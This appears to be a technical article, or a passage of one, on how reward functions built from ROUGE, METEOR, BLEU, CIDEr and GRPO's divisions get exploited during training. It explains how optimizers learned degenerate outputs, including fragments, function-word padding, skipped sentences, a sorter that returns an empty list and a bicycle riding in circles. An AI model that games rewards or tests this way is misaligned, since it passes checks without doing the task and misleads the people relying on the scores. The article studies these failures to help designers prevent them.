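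Clipping has a similar weakness. It counts words, so two sentences that give the same information in different words can both earn credit. A researcher commenting on hal's blog post *More complaining about automatic evaluation* (2008) described tuning a summarizer to pick whichever sentence raised ROUGE most. In a 2007 competition, the system ranked in the top 10 on all three ROUGE measures but 27th out of 30 on avoiding redundancy.

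### A penalty that made repetition pay

In image captioning, designers closed one loophole, noticed that they had opened another, and closed that too. *CIDEr* (2014) scores a caption against several human captions of the same image. It gives more weight to n-grams that are frequent in those captions and rare in captions of other images, so "the" counts for little and "giraffe" for a lot. It then takes the cosine similarity between the caption's weighted counts and those of the human captions, which measures how similar their proportions are.

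Proportions don't change when a caption repeats itself. If a candidate contains every word twice, all its single-word counts double and its similarity to the reference stays the same. To discourage captions of the wrong length, the paper proposed a variant, CIDEr-D, with a penalty based on the difference in length:

length factor = exp(−(difference in words)² / 72)

A five-word caption scored against a ten-word reference now keeps only 71% of its score. Without another change, a model could recover the rest by writing the same five words twice. The designers foresaw that a model might repeat words it was confident of until it reached the right length, so they also clipped the counts. If the reference contains each word once, the second copy gets no credit but still increases the candidate's total, which roughly halves the similarity. The designers also stopped treating different forms of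 a word as equal, so a caption needs the right word endings.

CIDEr-D's rankings had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the original CIDEr, and *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) adopted it for a public evaluation server. A later variant, *CIDEr-R* (2021), handles length and repetition in separate terms and combines them with a weighted geometric average. The length term allows a larger difference when the reference is long, and the other term explicitly penalizes repetition. Separate terms are easier to tune, but adding any penalty means scoring the degenerate outputs again, since the easiest way to avoid the penalty may be a new exploit.

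### A summarizer that learned to write fragments

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, tested the text-matching score ROUGE-L as a reward for training a summarizer of news articles. They first trained the summarizer by imitation, to predict the next word of human summaries. They then trained one version further with ROUGE-L as the only reward, and another with a mixture of that reward and continued imitation. For 100 articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 for how well it read and how well it captured the important points.

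| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The summarizer with the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L produced the least readable text by a wide margin, and its summaries were also less relevant. Its typical fault was a string of broken sentences towards the end. One summary of a motor race ends with "In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In." It also places the driver Jenson Button ahead of a rival in a race he never started. That summary had a ROUGE-1 of 50, against 41.58 for the imitation model's summary of the same article.

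The formula explains these fragments. Once the model has written the sentences that are fairly likely to match the reference, adding a few likely words can still extend the common subsequence, and the score doesn't depend on whether they form a sentence. By the threshold in the previous section, an extra word raises the expected F1 score whenever its probability of matching is more than half the current score. At a score of 0.4, that means any word with a better than 20% chance of matching. The researchers also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, and the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length, often stopping mid-sentence.

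A separate rule prevented the model from using the same three-word sequence twice in a final summary, so repetition was not the problem here. The rule reflects how human summaries almost never repeat such a sequence. It is an easy and effective way to block repetition, but it did not prevent the fragments.

Continued imitation did help with those. A fragment such as "In." is an unlikely continuation of a news summary, so the imitation part of the training discourages it even though the reward favors it. The mixture scored somewhat lower on ROUGE than the reward alone, but it got the best human ratings of the three. Imitation has a weight of only 0.0016 in the formula, against 0.9984 for the reward, but the two quantities are on different scales, so the weights are a poor guide to their relative influence.

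### Stories made of function words

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *No Metrics Are Perfect*, got more extreme results from a model that writes a short story about five photographs. They trained the same starting model with four different rewards and scored each resulting model on every measure.

| Reward in training | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 62.3 | 13.7 | 34.8 | 29.7 | 8.7 |
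| METEOR | 68.1 | 6.8 | 40.2 | 30.0 | 1.2 |
| ROUGE-L | 58.1 | 0 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 0 |
| BLEU | 62.1 | 13.9 | 34.6 | 29.0 | 8.9 |
| CIDEr | 61.9 | 13.8 | 34.9 | 29.7 | 8.1 |

(BLEU-1 uses single words only, and BLEU-4 uses runs of up to four.)

The model trained on METEOR had the highest METEOR score and wrote passages such as "They were to be a of the. They were to be in the." Nearly every word is a function word, a grammatical word that could appear in any story.

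METEOR's formula rewards padding a text with common words. Its mean is the F-beta score with b = 3, so a missing word weighs nine times as much as a superfluous one. By the same threshold as before, adding a word raises the mean on average if the word's chance of matching exceeds a tenth of the current mean. At a mean of 0.4 that is 4%, which words like "the" and "to" easily exceed. The penalty for broken-up matches discourages padding in principle, but it removes at most half the score, and matching short runs such as "to be" and "in the" reduces it. The exact weights have changed between versions of METEOR, so the 4% is only a guide.

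The model trained on ROUGE-L learned a different exploit, which was to repeat "we the was a . and to the ." over and over. A common subsequence can skip words, so a repeating cycle of function words can match many of the function words in the reference, in order. If the next function word in the reference is "to" and the cycle has just passed it, the match can use the "to" in the next repetition. Clipping doesn't prevent this, because each copy matches a different place in the reference. ROUGE-L penalizes scrambled word order, as the six-word example showed, but its tolerance of gaps allows this exploit in longer texts.

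Lin had already noticed that ROUGE-L gives the same score to an unbroken match and a scattered one, and had proposed a variant, ROUGE-W, that gives extra credit for consecutive words. Lin squared the run lengths, so 25 isolated matches in a 50-word reference yield a recall of 0.1, while a single run of 25 words yields 0.5. ROUGE-L gives both 0.5. The cycle of function words would have scored much lower under ROUGE-W.

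Training on BLEU or CIDEr did not produce nonsense, but it achieved little. The BLEU-trained model gained 0.2 points of BLEU-4, and the CIDEr-trained model's CIDEr score fell. Wang and colleagues attribute this to sparse rewards. Many sensible stories, including one about delicious food at a restaurant, scored close to zero because two people describing the same photographs seldom use the same three or four words in a row. A rule strict enough to exclude nonsense may therefore also exclude most good answers, leaving the model little to learn from. Judges asked to identify the human story in a pair chose the machine's or were unsure 28.3% of the time for the imitation model, 32.1% for the BLEU-trained model and 19.7% for the CIDEr-trained model.

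*What Makes A Good Story?* (2019), which worked on the same task, found that training on BLEU could do harm without producing obvious nonsense. Its BLEU-trained model scored higher than rival systems on BLEU-4, METEOR and ROUGE-L. But when judges compared its stories with those of a model trained on a purpose-built composite reward, they preferred the BLEU-trained model's for relevance only 17.6% of the time and the composite-reward model's 74.5% of the time. The plain imitation model did better against the composite-reward model, at 27.0% to 64.1%. The comparison is indirect, but it suggests that training on BLEU raised the scores while making the stories less relevant.

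### Agreement with human ratings

The designers of these scores had checked them against human judgement, and METEOR's emphasis on recall came from such a check. Banerjee and Lavie measured how well each formula's scores correlated with human ratings of seven Chinese-to-English translation systems. BLEU had a correlation of 0.817, precision alone 0.752 and recall alone 0.941. The recall-heavy mean reached 0.952, and the penalty for broken-up matches raised it to 0.964.

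Those systems all produced ordinary translations. None padded its output with function words, so the data could not show how much padding would raise a METEOR score. Precision looked almost redundant for the same reason. A high correlation on ordinary outputs is evidence only about those outputs, and training moves the model away from them if other outputs score higher.

The correlations above are between averages for whole systems, but a reward has to rank individual outputs for the same prompt. This is a problem for training even before any exploit appears. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) compared metric scores for individual summaries with human ratings, using 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 news articles. The correlation with overall quality was 0.29 for ROUGE-1 and 0.31 for both BLEU-4 and METEOR. For every metric, more than half of the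 summaries it scored as good were not good according to the human raters.

Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, reanalyzed the human-rated summaries from Paulus and colleagues. The three ROUGE scores had correlations of only 0.12 to 0.14 with readability and 0.18 with relevance. They also tested a measure in which one program generates questions from the article and another tries to answer them from the summary. A program trained on normal sentences will have trouble finding answers in a string of fragments, even if it contains the right words. The answering program's confidence in the right answers correlated at 0.33 with readability and 0.31 with relevance. These correlations are still weak, but a reward that combined this measure with ROUGE-L produced better summaries than ROUGE alone, according to both human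 ratings and automatic scores.

### The empty list that counted as sorted

Order constraints can fail outside language too. GenProg repairs software automatically by searching for code changes that make a program pass a set of tests. In 2013 Westley Weimer, one of its creators, described its repair of a faulty sorting program whose tests checked only that the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed the tests. Lehman and colleagues retell the story in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such cases.

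The sorting test checks only that each number is no larger than the next. An empty list or a list with one number passes because there is nothing to compare, and a list of a hundred zeros passes too. A sound test would also check that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. ROUGE-1 has the opposite problem because it counts words but ignores their order. Sorting, like most tasks in which order matters, needs both checks.

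More generally, a rule about every element is satisfied when there are no elements, even if the rule sounds strict. A report with no citations satisfies "every citation must exist", and a solution with no steps satisfies "no step may contain an error".

Suppose an output fails if any of its items breaks the rule, and each item has a 5% chance of doing so, independently of the others. An output with 20 items passes 36% of the time, one with 5 items passes 77% of the time, and an empty one always passes. Training on such a rule will tend to shorten outputs even if the model never tries leaving them blank. The remedy is to add a requirement that an empty output cannot meet, such as a list of required items or a minimum number of them.

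### When BLEU works as a reward

Despite the record so far, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *BLEUBERI* that text matching can work as a training reward, and theirs is the main evidence for it. They used BLEU to train language models to follow general instructions. They first found that BLEU agreed with human preferences between answers about as often as strong reward models did. (A reward model is a separate neural network trained on human preferences to score outputs.) They then selected instructions that were hard for the model and trained on them with GRPO, using BLEU as the reward. The resulting models were competitive with models trained on a reward model's scores across four benchmarks and three starting models. Human raters judged the two groups to be on a par in quality, and the BLEU-trained models' outputs were more factually grounded.

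Several conditions here differ from those in the earlier failures. The references were high-quality, and strong language models can supply many of them. Good answers to the same instruction also tend to share more phrasing than different people's stories about the same photographs, so fewer good answers score zero. The starting models were also far more fluent than the summarization and storytelling models of 2017 and 2018, so they rarely produce strings of function words for training to reinforce.

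The choice of BLEU probably mattered too. Of the four rewards that Wang and colleagues tried, METEOR and ROUGE-L led to nonsense. METEOR weights recall heavily and caps its penalty for scattered matches, and ROUGE-L allows gaps between matched words. BLEU limits credit for repeated words and also scores runs of up to four words, so a model gains less from words that would fit anywhere.

BLEU also seems more dependable when the texts it compares are similar in kind. Callison-Burch and colleagues looked at seven entries in a 2005 translation contest, one of which people had helped to edit. Human judges ranked that entry first, while BLEU ranked it sixth. BLEU explained 14% of the variation in how much of the meaning the seven entries conveyed, but 87% when the edited entry was left out. In GRPO, all the outputs in a group come from one model, which is closer to the case where BLEU did well.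 But if the model finds a good way of answering that looks nothing like the references, training on BLEU will discourage it.

A rise in BLEU alone is still weak evidence of improvement. In *Differentiable lower bound for expected BLEU score*, Zhukov, Golikov and Kretov (2017) used reinforcement learning to train a German-to-English translation model on BLEU, which raised its score from 26.60 to 27.16. Training on a smooth approximation to BLEU, which doesn't require trial and error, raised it to 27.83. They collected no human ratings, so it is unclear whether the translations improved. The case for *BLEUBERI* is stronger because it rests on benchmarks and human judgements separate from the reward. But it applies to fluent models with good references, and tasks that lack either will probably give results closer to those of 2018.

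## Choosing what to divide by

A ratio goes up when its numerator grows or its denominator shrinks, so dividing by a quantity rewards the model for changing it. Precision divides by the size of the output, so it favours short outputs. Averaging over a larger pool, such as all the sentences in a test or all the words in an answer, can also hide a bad part among harmless ones. Some of these divisions are in the training method rather than the reward itself, so the reward's designer may never see them.

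### BLEU's brevity penalty

The n-gram precisions in BLEU favour short candidates, so its designers multiplied them by a brevity penalty. With c for the length of the candidate, r for the length of the reference, and p₁ to p₄ for the precisions of runs of one to four words:

brevity penalty = exp(1 − r/c) if c is less than r, otherwise 1

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

If the reference is "Io orbits Jupiter faster than Europa" and the candidate is "Io orbits Jupiter faster", all four precisions are 1, so the score equals the brevity penalty, exp(1 − 6/4) = 0.61. The penalty would be 0.82 for a five-word candidate, 0.37 for three words and 0.007 for one. The formula has no separate penalty for long candidates because unmatched words already lower the precisions. Adding two meaningless words to the four-word candidate removes the brevity penalty but lowers the score to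 0.51.

When there are several references, the original rule sets r to the reference length closest to the candidate's. This can penalize a longer candidate but not a shorter one. If the references have 10 and 14 words, a 13-word candidate is penalized because its length is closer to 14, while an 11-word candidate is not. A later convention always uses the shortest reference, so shorter translations can avoid the penalty as references are added.

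### Short translations in a long corpus

BLEU's designers meant it for whole test sets. BLEU adds up the matches in all the sentences and divides by the total number of n-grams in the candidates. It also compares total lengths, so a long translation of one sentence can make up for a short translation of another. In 2008, Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues described three cases from their own work in which this led to questionable or even absurd gains (*Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms*).

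Suppose a test has 100 sentences with 20-word references, 2,000 words in total. A system that writes 22 words per sentence reaches 2,002 words after 91 translations, so it can leave the other nine blank without a brevity penalty. The blanks add no matches and no n-grams, so they don't lower precision either, and precision rises if the system skips the sentences it translates worst.

Chiang and colleagues let a translation system, tuned to maximize BLEU, skip whole sentences. It dropped 8.6% of the test input, and its score went from 39.3 to 39.1, which was not a significant decrease. When they let it drop individual words instead, the score rose to 40.1. Some of that gain may be deserved, since some Chinese words have no English counterpart. But the system also dropped words that mattered. Its translation of a headline about urban construction attracting foreign investment in Qinghai mentioned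 neither the construction nor Qinghai.

In another case, tuning separate systems for Arabic news reports and weblogs improved the BLEU score for each but lowered the score for the two together. The length ratio in the table is the length of the output divided by that of the reference.

| Test set | BLEU, one system for both | Length ratio | BLEU, separate systems | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
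| News | 47.9 | 1.14 | 51.1 | 0.98 |
| Weblogs | 16.3 | 0.87 | 16.8 | 0.95 |
| Both together | 31.5 | 0.97 | 30.4 | 0.96 |

The single system's translations were too long for the news reports and too short for the weblogs. Scored alone, its weblog translations have a brevity penalty of 0.86, but the penalty in the combined test is a milder 0.97. Pooling also raised its precision, because more of its words were in the news reports, where a word is much more likely to match.

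The remaining case was a significance test that replaced one sentence at a time with a rival system's translation. If the original translations are slightly too long overall, any one replacement can be very short without incurring a penalty, and each replacement can use the same excess length because the swaps are made separately. Under this test, each of two systems was significantly better than the other.

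The remedy was to cap each sentence's contribution to the total length at the length of its own reference. In the example of 100 sentences, the 91 translations now count as 1,820 words, which gives a penalty of 0.91. Under this strict brevity penalty, the system that skipped sentences scored 34.5, while the same system without deletions scored 36.9. After retraining with the strict penalty, it no longer skipped sentences in the test. Separate systems for news and weblogs also scored slightly higher in all three rows. The organizers of a Chinese translation evaluation adopted the revised score (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2009, *Introduction to China's CWMT2008 Machine Translation Evaluation*).

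Checking agreement with human judges would not have shown that a length penalty was needed. Chiang and colleagues also designed a score that subtracts points for superfluous words, and its average correlation with human judgements was 0.716. When they changed the setting so that every superfluous word added points, without limit, the correlation rose to 0.789. They suspected that the comparison included too few systems, and suggested adding some deliberately bad ones with very short or very long outputs.

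GRPO scores each output separately, so one answer's length cannot compensate for another's. But this can still happen within a single output if it has several parts and the reward pools them. Suppose a prompt asks ten questions and the reward is the share of claims in the reply that are correct. The model can then skip the hardest question and write more about the easiest. If the reward instead averages ten separate scores, with a zero for each missing answer, writing more about the easiest question can't make up for skipping the hardest.

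### Smoothing one part of a formula

Scoring sentences one at a time creates a different difficulty for BLEU. Many decent translations score zero because they share no run of four words with the reference. A common solution, BLEU+1, adds one to both the matches and the total for each run length:

smoothed precision = (matches + 1) / (n-grams in candidate + 1)

Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, explain why the extra match in BLEU+1 favours short outputs. Adding a match is like adding the same word to both texts, so the reference should be one word longer too. BLEU+1 leaves the brevity penalty unchanged, so a short candidate gains from the extra match without being penalised against the longer reference.

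The sentence about Io shows the effect. The candidate "Io circles Jupiter more quickly than Europa" is accurate, but only four of its words and one pair of neighbouring words match. Its smoothed precisions are 5/8, 2/7, 1/6 and 1/5, and its score is 0.28. Everything in the fragment "faster than Europa" matches. It has no run of four words, but smoothing turns 0/0 into 1/1, a perfect precision. Its score is therefore just the brevity penalty, 0.37, which is higher than the accurate sentence's score. If we also add one to the length of the reference, the accurate sentence still scores 0.28 and the fragment drops to 0.26.

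Nakov and colleagues tested this with PRO, a program that tunes a translation system by comparing pairs of candidate translations of the same sentence. In the worst of three tests, its translations of the tuning data were 95.2% as long as the references. Smoothing the brevity penalty as well raised the length to 99.1% and BLEU on new text from 26.45 to 27.10. The length also improved in the other two tests, though BLEU rose by only 0.20 and 0.04.

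Scoring sentences in isolation also contributed to the short translations. A translation that is slightly too long loses precision and gets no credit for offsetting a short one elsewhere, so every sentence tends to err on the short side. When the researchers scored each candidate as part of a running collection of translations, the overall length on the tuning data was exactly right in all three tests. Another tuning program that usually gets lengths right produced short translations when they gave it BLEU+1 for single sentences. They also tried letting the penalty rise above 1, as a bonus for long candidates, but in two of the tests the translations became too long and BLEU fell.

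Corpus scoring thus gets the overall length right but lets a system neglect some sentences. Sentence scoring prevents this but can make outputs slightly too short. A reward has to score individual outputs, so anyone using BLEU for training should check how their program smooths the score. Scoring a three-word fragment is a quick way to check.

### When nothing divides by length

Leaving out the division can also favour short outputs. A neural translation system traditionally picks the translation with the highest total log-probability, the sum of the logarithms of its words' probabilities. Each logarithm is at most zero, so another word nearly always lowers the total. Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, showed this bias in a Russian-to-English system. When the system kept 10 partial translations during its search, its BLEU score was 24.9. When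 it kept 1,000, the score was 3.7 and 37.3% of the outputs were empty.

The formula had always favoured empty translations, but a narrow search discarded them early, before the running totals of longer translations had fallen below theirs. Dividing the total by the number of words brought the wide search back to 25.3, and adding a fixed bonus for each word brought it to 25.7. A flaw in a scoring formula can therefore stay hidden until a search for high scores, such as training on a reward, is thorough enough to find it.

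### GRPO divides by the length of the answer

In GRPO the division by length happens after the reward formula has done its work. The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the short pieces of text that the model writes one at a time. Its logarithm is therefore a sum with one term per token, and an update that follows the expected reward applies the full advantage to every token. GRPO in its original form takes an average instead:

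weight of each token = advantage / number of tokens in the output

| Answer | Advantage | Tokens | Weight of each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and short | +1 | 100 | +0.01 |
| Right and long | +1 | 1,000 | +0.001 |
| Wrong and short | −1 | 100 | −0.01 |
| Wrong and long | −1 | 1,000 | −0.001 |

The two wrong answers have the same reward, but training lowers the probability of each token in the long one only a tenth as strongly. Among right answers, it raises the probability of each token more strongly in the short one. The model therefore tends to write shorter right answers and longer wrong ones, even though the reward does not depend on length.

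In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias and proposed a fix. Researchers had often taken answers growing longer during training as a sign that models were learning to reason, but the paper argues that some of the growth comes from dividing by length. The team also found the same mistake in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, which divided by length even though PPO's formula does not.

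One set of figures in the paper is weaker evidence than it may look. On 500 mathematics questions, wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with GRPO, averaged 8,206 characters and right ones averaged 4,965. But the ratio was almost the same in the model it started from, whose averages were 1,039 and 621. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that harder questions need longer answers and also produce more errors.

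A direct comparison is more convincing. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with ordinary GRPO and with Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which drops the divisions by length and by the spread of the rewards. In practice the program divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum permitted length, so every token of both wrong answers in the table gets the same weight. With ordinary GRPO, answers kept getting longer even when the reward was barely improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers on the test questions substantially shorter, without hurting accuracy. A version of Llama 3.2 with extra training in mathematics showed the same contrast.

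The researchers also trained a 7B model with Dr. GRPO for 27 hours on eight processors, and it answered 43.3% of the AIME 2024 problems correctly. This shows that the repaired method works well, but not how much the repair contributed, because they did no matching run with ordinary GRPO.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, provide evidence that the growth comes from wrong answers. They trained a model on arithmetic puzzles by several methods. Wrong answers first got shorter and then much longer under GRPO, and also under a simpler method that made right answers likelier and wrong ones less likely. When training used only the right answers, the length of wrong answers stayed close to that of right ones. However, this model solved only 53.6% of the puzzles, compared with 71.4% for GRPO, so ignoring wrong answers is a costly way to control length. (For a smaller model,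 it solved more puzzles than GRPO.)

Discarding long answers before the update doesn't necessarily help either. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, tried a published method that samples 16 answers and trains on only the eight shortest. Both of their models ended up giving longer answers than they did without the method. They suspect the models never learned to avoid long wrong answers, because training no longer included them.

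The division matters more when answer lengths vary more. If all the answers to a question are equally long, it treats them all alike. In an untuned Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, the standard deviation of the lengths of answers to the same question was 1.10 times their mean. Nohara and colleagues found that training this model with GRPO was unstable and left wrong answers much longer than right ones. In a model that had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger one, this ratio was 0.45 and training was stable. They also tested dividing by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token equal weight.

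### The same division in GSPO

The bias can also make answers shorter. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that the bias is pronounced in a variant of GRPO called Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), but not very significant in GRPO itself, where right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so in GRPO the push towards short right answers has about the same total weight as the push towards long wrong ones.

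GSPO upsets this balance through clipping, a safeguard that ignores an update once the model's probabilities have moved too far from those it had when it produced the answers. GRPO applies the limit to each token, while GSPO applies it to the whole answer and so discards far more tokens. A common setting also allows a larger change upwards than downwards, so the discarded answers are more often wrong than right. Most of the remaining tokens come from right answers, for which the division favours shorter ones.

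In otherwise identical runs with a model that reads images and text, answers became steadily shorter under GSPO but not under GRPO. The proposed fix multiplies each answer's contribution by its length, which cancels the division. It lengthened the average answer on held-out questions from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens for a 7B model and from 6,757 to 11,014 for a 30B model. The 7B model's average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 41.3%, and the 30B model's average accuracy on two years of AIME problems rose from 68.0% to 80.0%.

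Removing the division made wrong answers shorter in the Dr. GRPO experiments but made answers longer here. The results are compatible because the direction of the bias depends on whether wrong or right answers dominate the updates. Answer length also depends on the training questions. When the researchers added mathematics problems that needed more reasoning, the image-and-text model's answers grew longer even under GSPO.

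Longer answers are not a goal in themselves. Nohara and colleagues trained models with different length penalties and found that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, one model scored 24.7% with answers of about 6,600 tokens. When trained without a penalty, it gave answers of more than 12,000 tokens and scored 19.5%.

### Dividing by the spread of the rewards

The other division in GRPO is by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how spread out they are:

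advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the size of a small bonus irrelevant in some groups of answers. Suppose all eight answers to a question are wrong and score 0, except for one that gets a bonus of 0.1 for using the right format. The mean is 0.0125 and the standard deviation is 0.033, so this answer has an advantage of 0.0875 / 0.033, or about 2.65. With a bonus of 1, the mean and the standard deviation would both be ten times as large, so the advantage would be the same.

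| Bonus for one answer in eight | Standard deviation | Advantage with the division | Advantage without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00033 | 2.65 | 0.000875 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 2.65 | 0.0875 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 2.65 | 0.875 |

In general, if one answer in a group of G scores higher than the rest and the rest are equal, its advantage is √(G − 1). (Some programs calculate the standard deviation slightly differently, which gives 2.47 for a group of eight, but that doesn't depend on the bonus either.)

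Making a bonus small keeps it from competing with correctness only in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. Suppose four of the eight answers are right and one of the wrong ones gets the 0.1 formatting bonus. The right answers have an advantage of 1.00, the wrong answer with the bonus has −0.84, and the other wrong answers have −1.05. The bonus makes little difference, and training still makes the formatted wrong answer less likely. But when every answer is wrong, as often happens on the hardest questions, training can reward only formatting, and it does so at full strength however small the bonus is.

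The GSPO experiments used a reward of this kind, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0.5 for the right format, and compared answers in groups of eight. They also deducted up to 0.3 points as an answer approached the maximum length. In the runs with images, an answer 17 tokens over the threshold for this deduction lost about 0.01 points. If all eight answers would otherwise have scored the same and only that one was over the threshold, the deduction would give it an advantage of −2.65.

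Even without bonuses, dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is largest when half the answers are right, so dividing by it gives relatively more weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Liu, Chen and colleagues call this a difficulty bias. For example, in groups of 16 answers, the absolute values of the undivided advantages in a group with one right answer add up to 23% of the total for a group with eight. Dividing by the standard deviation raises this to 48%.

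The extra weight on hard questions applies equally to correct answers and to the verifier's mistakes. If all 16 answers are wrong and the verifier accepts one, that answer gets an advantage of 3.87, compared with 0.94 without the division. Some designers may still want the extra weight, because right answers to hard questions are rare and valuable.

Dr. GRPO removes this division too, so a bonus of 0.1 has a tenth of the effect of a bonus of 1. Another option is dividing by the spread across a whole batch of questions, which Liu, Chen and colleagues describe as more common in reinforcement learning. If the spread of the batch is 0.4, the lone formatted answer has an advantage of 0.22 instead of 2.65. The choice of divisor also affects rewards based on a model's stated confidence, as the section on confidence explains.

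Neither change makes a small bonus harmless. In a group where every answer is wrong, the formatted answer still has the only positive advantage, so training reinforces it. The optimizer can also restore some of the bonus's strength. AdamW, which both the GSPO experiments and Nohara and colleagues used, scales each update according to the size of recent ones. If nearly all the groups in a stretch of training consist of wrong answers, the updates are small and AdamW enlarges them. Awarding the format bonus only to correct answers is more reliable because it removes the bonus from these groups.

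## Adding, averaging, gating or taking the worst part

A designer can combine two parts of a reward by adding them, averaging them, taking the lower score, or gating one on the other, such as by awarding a format bonus only to correct answers. Each method makes a different exploit easy.

### Four rules on the same step scores

Suppose a program scores each step of a mathematical solution from 0 to 1. An honest solution reaches the right answer in four steps, which score 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 (the hard step) and 0.8. Restating the problem also counts as a step and always scores 0.9. The gate in the last column gives the mean step score if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise.

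| Output | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Gated mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 3.2 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| Honest solution plus four restatements | 6.8 | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| Right answer, hard step left out | 2.6 | 0.87 | 0.8 | 0.87 |
| One restatement, no answer | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Eight restatements, no answer | 7.2 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0 |

An extra step raises the sum whenever its score is above zero, so eight restatements get the highest sum without solving anything. An extra step raises the mean only if it scores above the current mean, and leaving out a weak step also raises the mean. An extra step can never raise the minimum, so the safest choice is to write very little. The gate scores the outputs with no answer zero, but among right answers it has the same weaknesses as the rule used to score them, which here is the mean.

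The sum favours long outputs only because every score is positive. If the designer subtracts 1 from each score, so that a perfect step earns 0, the honest solution totals −0.8 and a single restatement totals −0.1. An output with no steps then scores highest, with a total of 0. Shifting the scores doesn't change how the mean or the minimum ranks these outputs, but both are undefined for an output with no steps, as precision is for an empty answer.

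### The bicycle that rode in circles

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a well-known failure of an added bonus. The researchers trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The program would rarely reach the goal by chance, so they also rewarded progress towards it, a practice called reward shaping. They did not penalize riding away, so the program learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus on the part of each lap that led towards the goal.

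If a bicycle earns one point for each metre it moves closer to a goal, riding in a circle 10 metres across earns it about 10 points a lap when the goal is far away. Riding straight to a goal 100 metres away earns 100 points once, which the circling bicycle matches after ten laps. Subtracting a point for each metre it moves away would make the gains and losses of a lap cancel.

They cancel exactly only if early and late rewards count equally. Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. A lap that gains first and loses later then makes a small profit. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that avoids this. The designer assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as a measure of how close it is to the goal. A move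 from s to s′ then earns

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Take a loop that goes from a place with potential 2 to a place with potential 3 and back, with γ = 0.9.

| Bonus | Move out | Move back, after discounting | Whole loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Plain difference | 1 | 0.9 × (2 − 3) = −0.9 | 0.1 |
| Discounted difference | 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 | 0.9 × (0.9 × 2 − 3) = −1.08 | −0.38 |

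The −0.38 looks like a charge for looping, but the learner gets it back later. When we add up the discounted bonuses along a route of T moves, every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves

total bonus = γᵀΦ(last) − Φ(first)

If the potential is zero wherever the task ends, the bonuses total −Φ(first), which is −2 here, whatever route the learner takes. A learner that makes the loop first receives −0.38 for it and returns to potential 2. The remaining bonuses are worth −2 from there, or −1.62 after discounting over the loop's two moves. The total is still −2, so the learner gains nothing from the loop.

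Ng and colleagues prove that a bonus of this form never changes which policies are best. They also prove that any other form may change them unless the designer knows more about the task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that single moves within a loop can still earn a positive bonus, as the move out does here, because only the loop's total is fixed.

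When GRPO gives each output one total score and there is no discounting, a potential-based bonus adds the same constant to every output for a prompt, because they all start from the same situation. Subtracting the group mean removes that constant, so the bonus can affect training only if the method gives credit to individual steps.

### What the theorem leaves open

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) deliberately repeated the bicycle mistake. Their agent had to cross a small grid to a goal, through the only gap in a wall or line of lava, while seeing only the squares near it. With a bonus for progress and no penalty for retreat, none of 20 runs learned the task. Moving to a neighbouring square and back takes six actions, including the turns, and earns up to 0.118. With γ = 0.99, repeating this forever is worth up to 0.118 / (1 − 0.99⁶), or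 about 2.0, while the task's own reward for reaching the goal is at most 1.

Putting the same straight-line distance in potential-based form removed the exploit but didn't help the agent learn. On the lava task, agents with this bonus had a final success rate of 61%, compared with 76% for agents without a bonus, a difference well within the variation between runs. A potential based on the shortest path around the obstacles raised the success rate to 93%. The theorem holds for all of these potentials because it concerns which policy is best, not how quickly training finds it.

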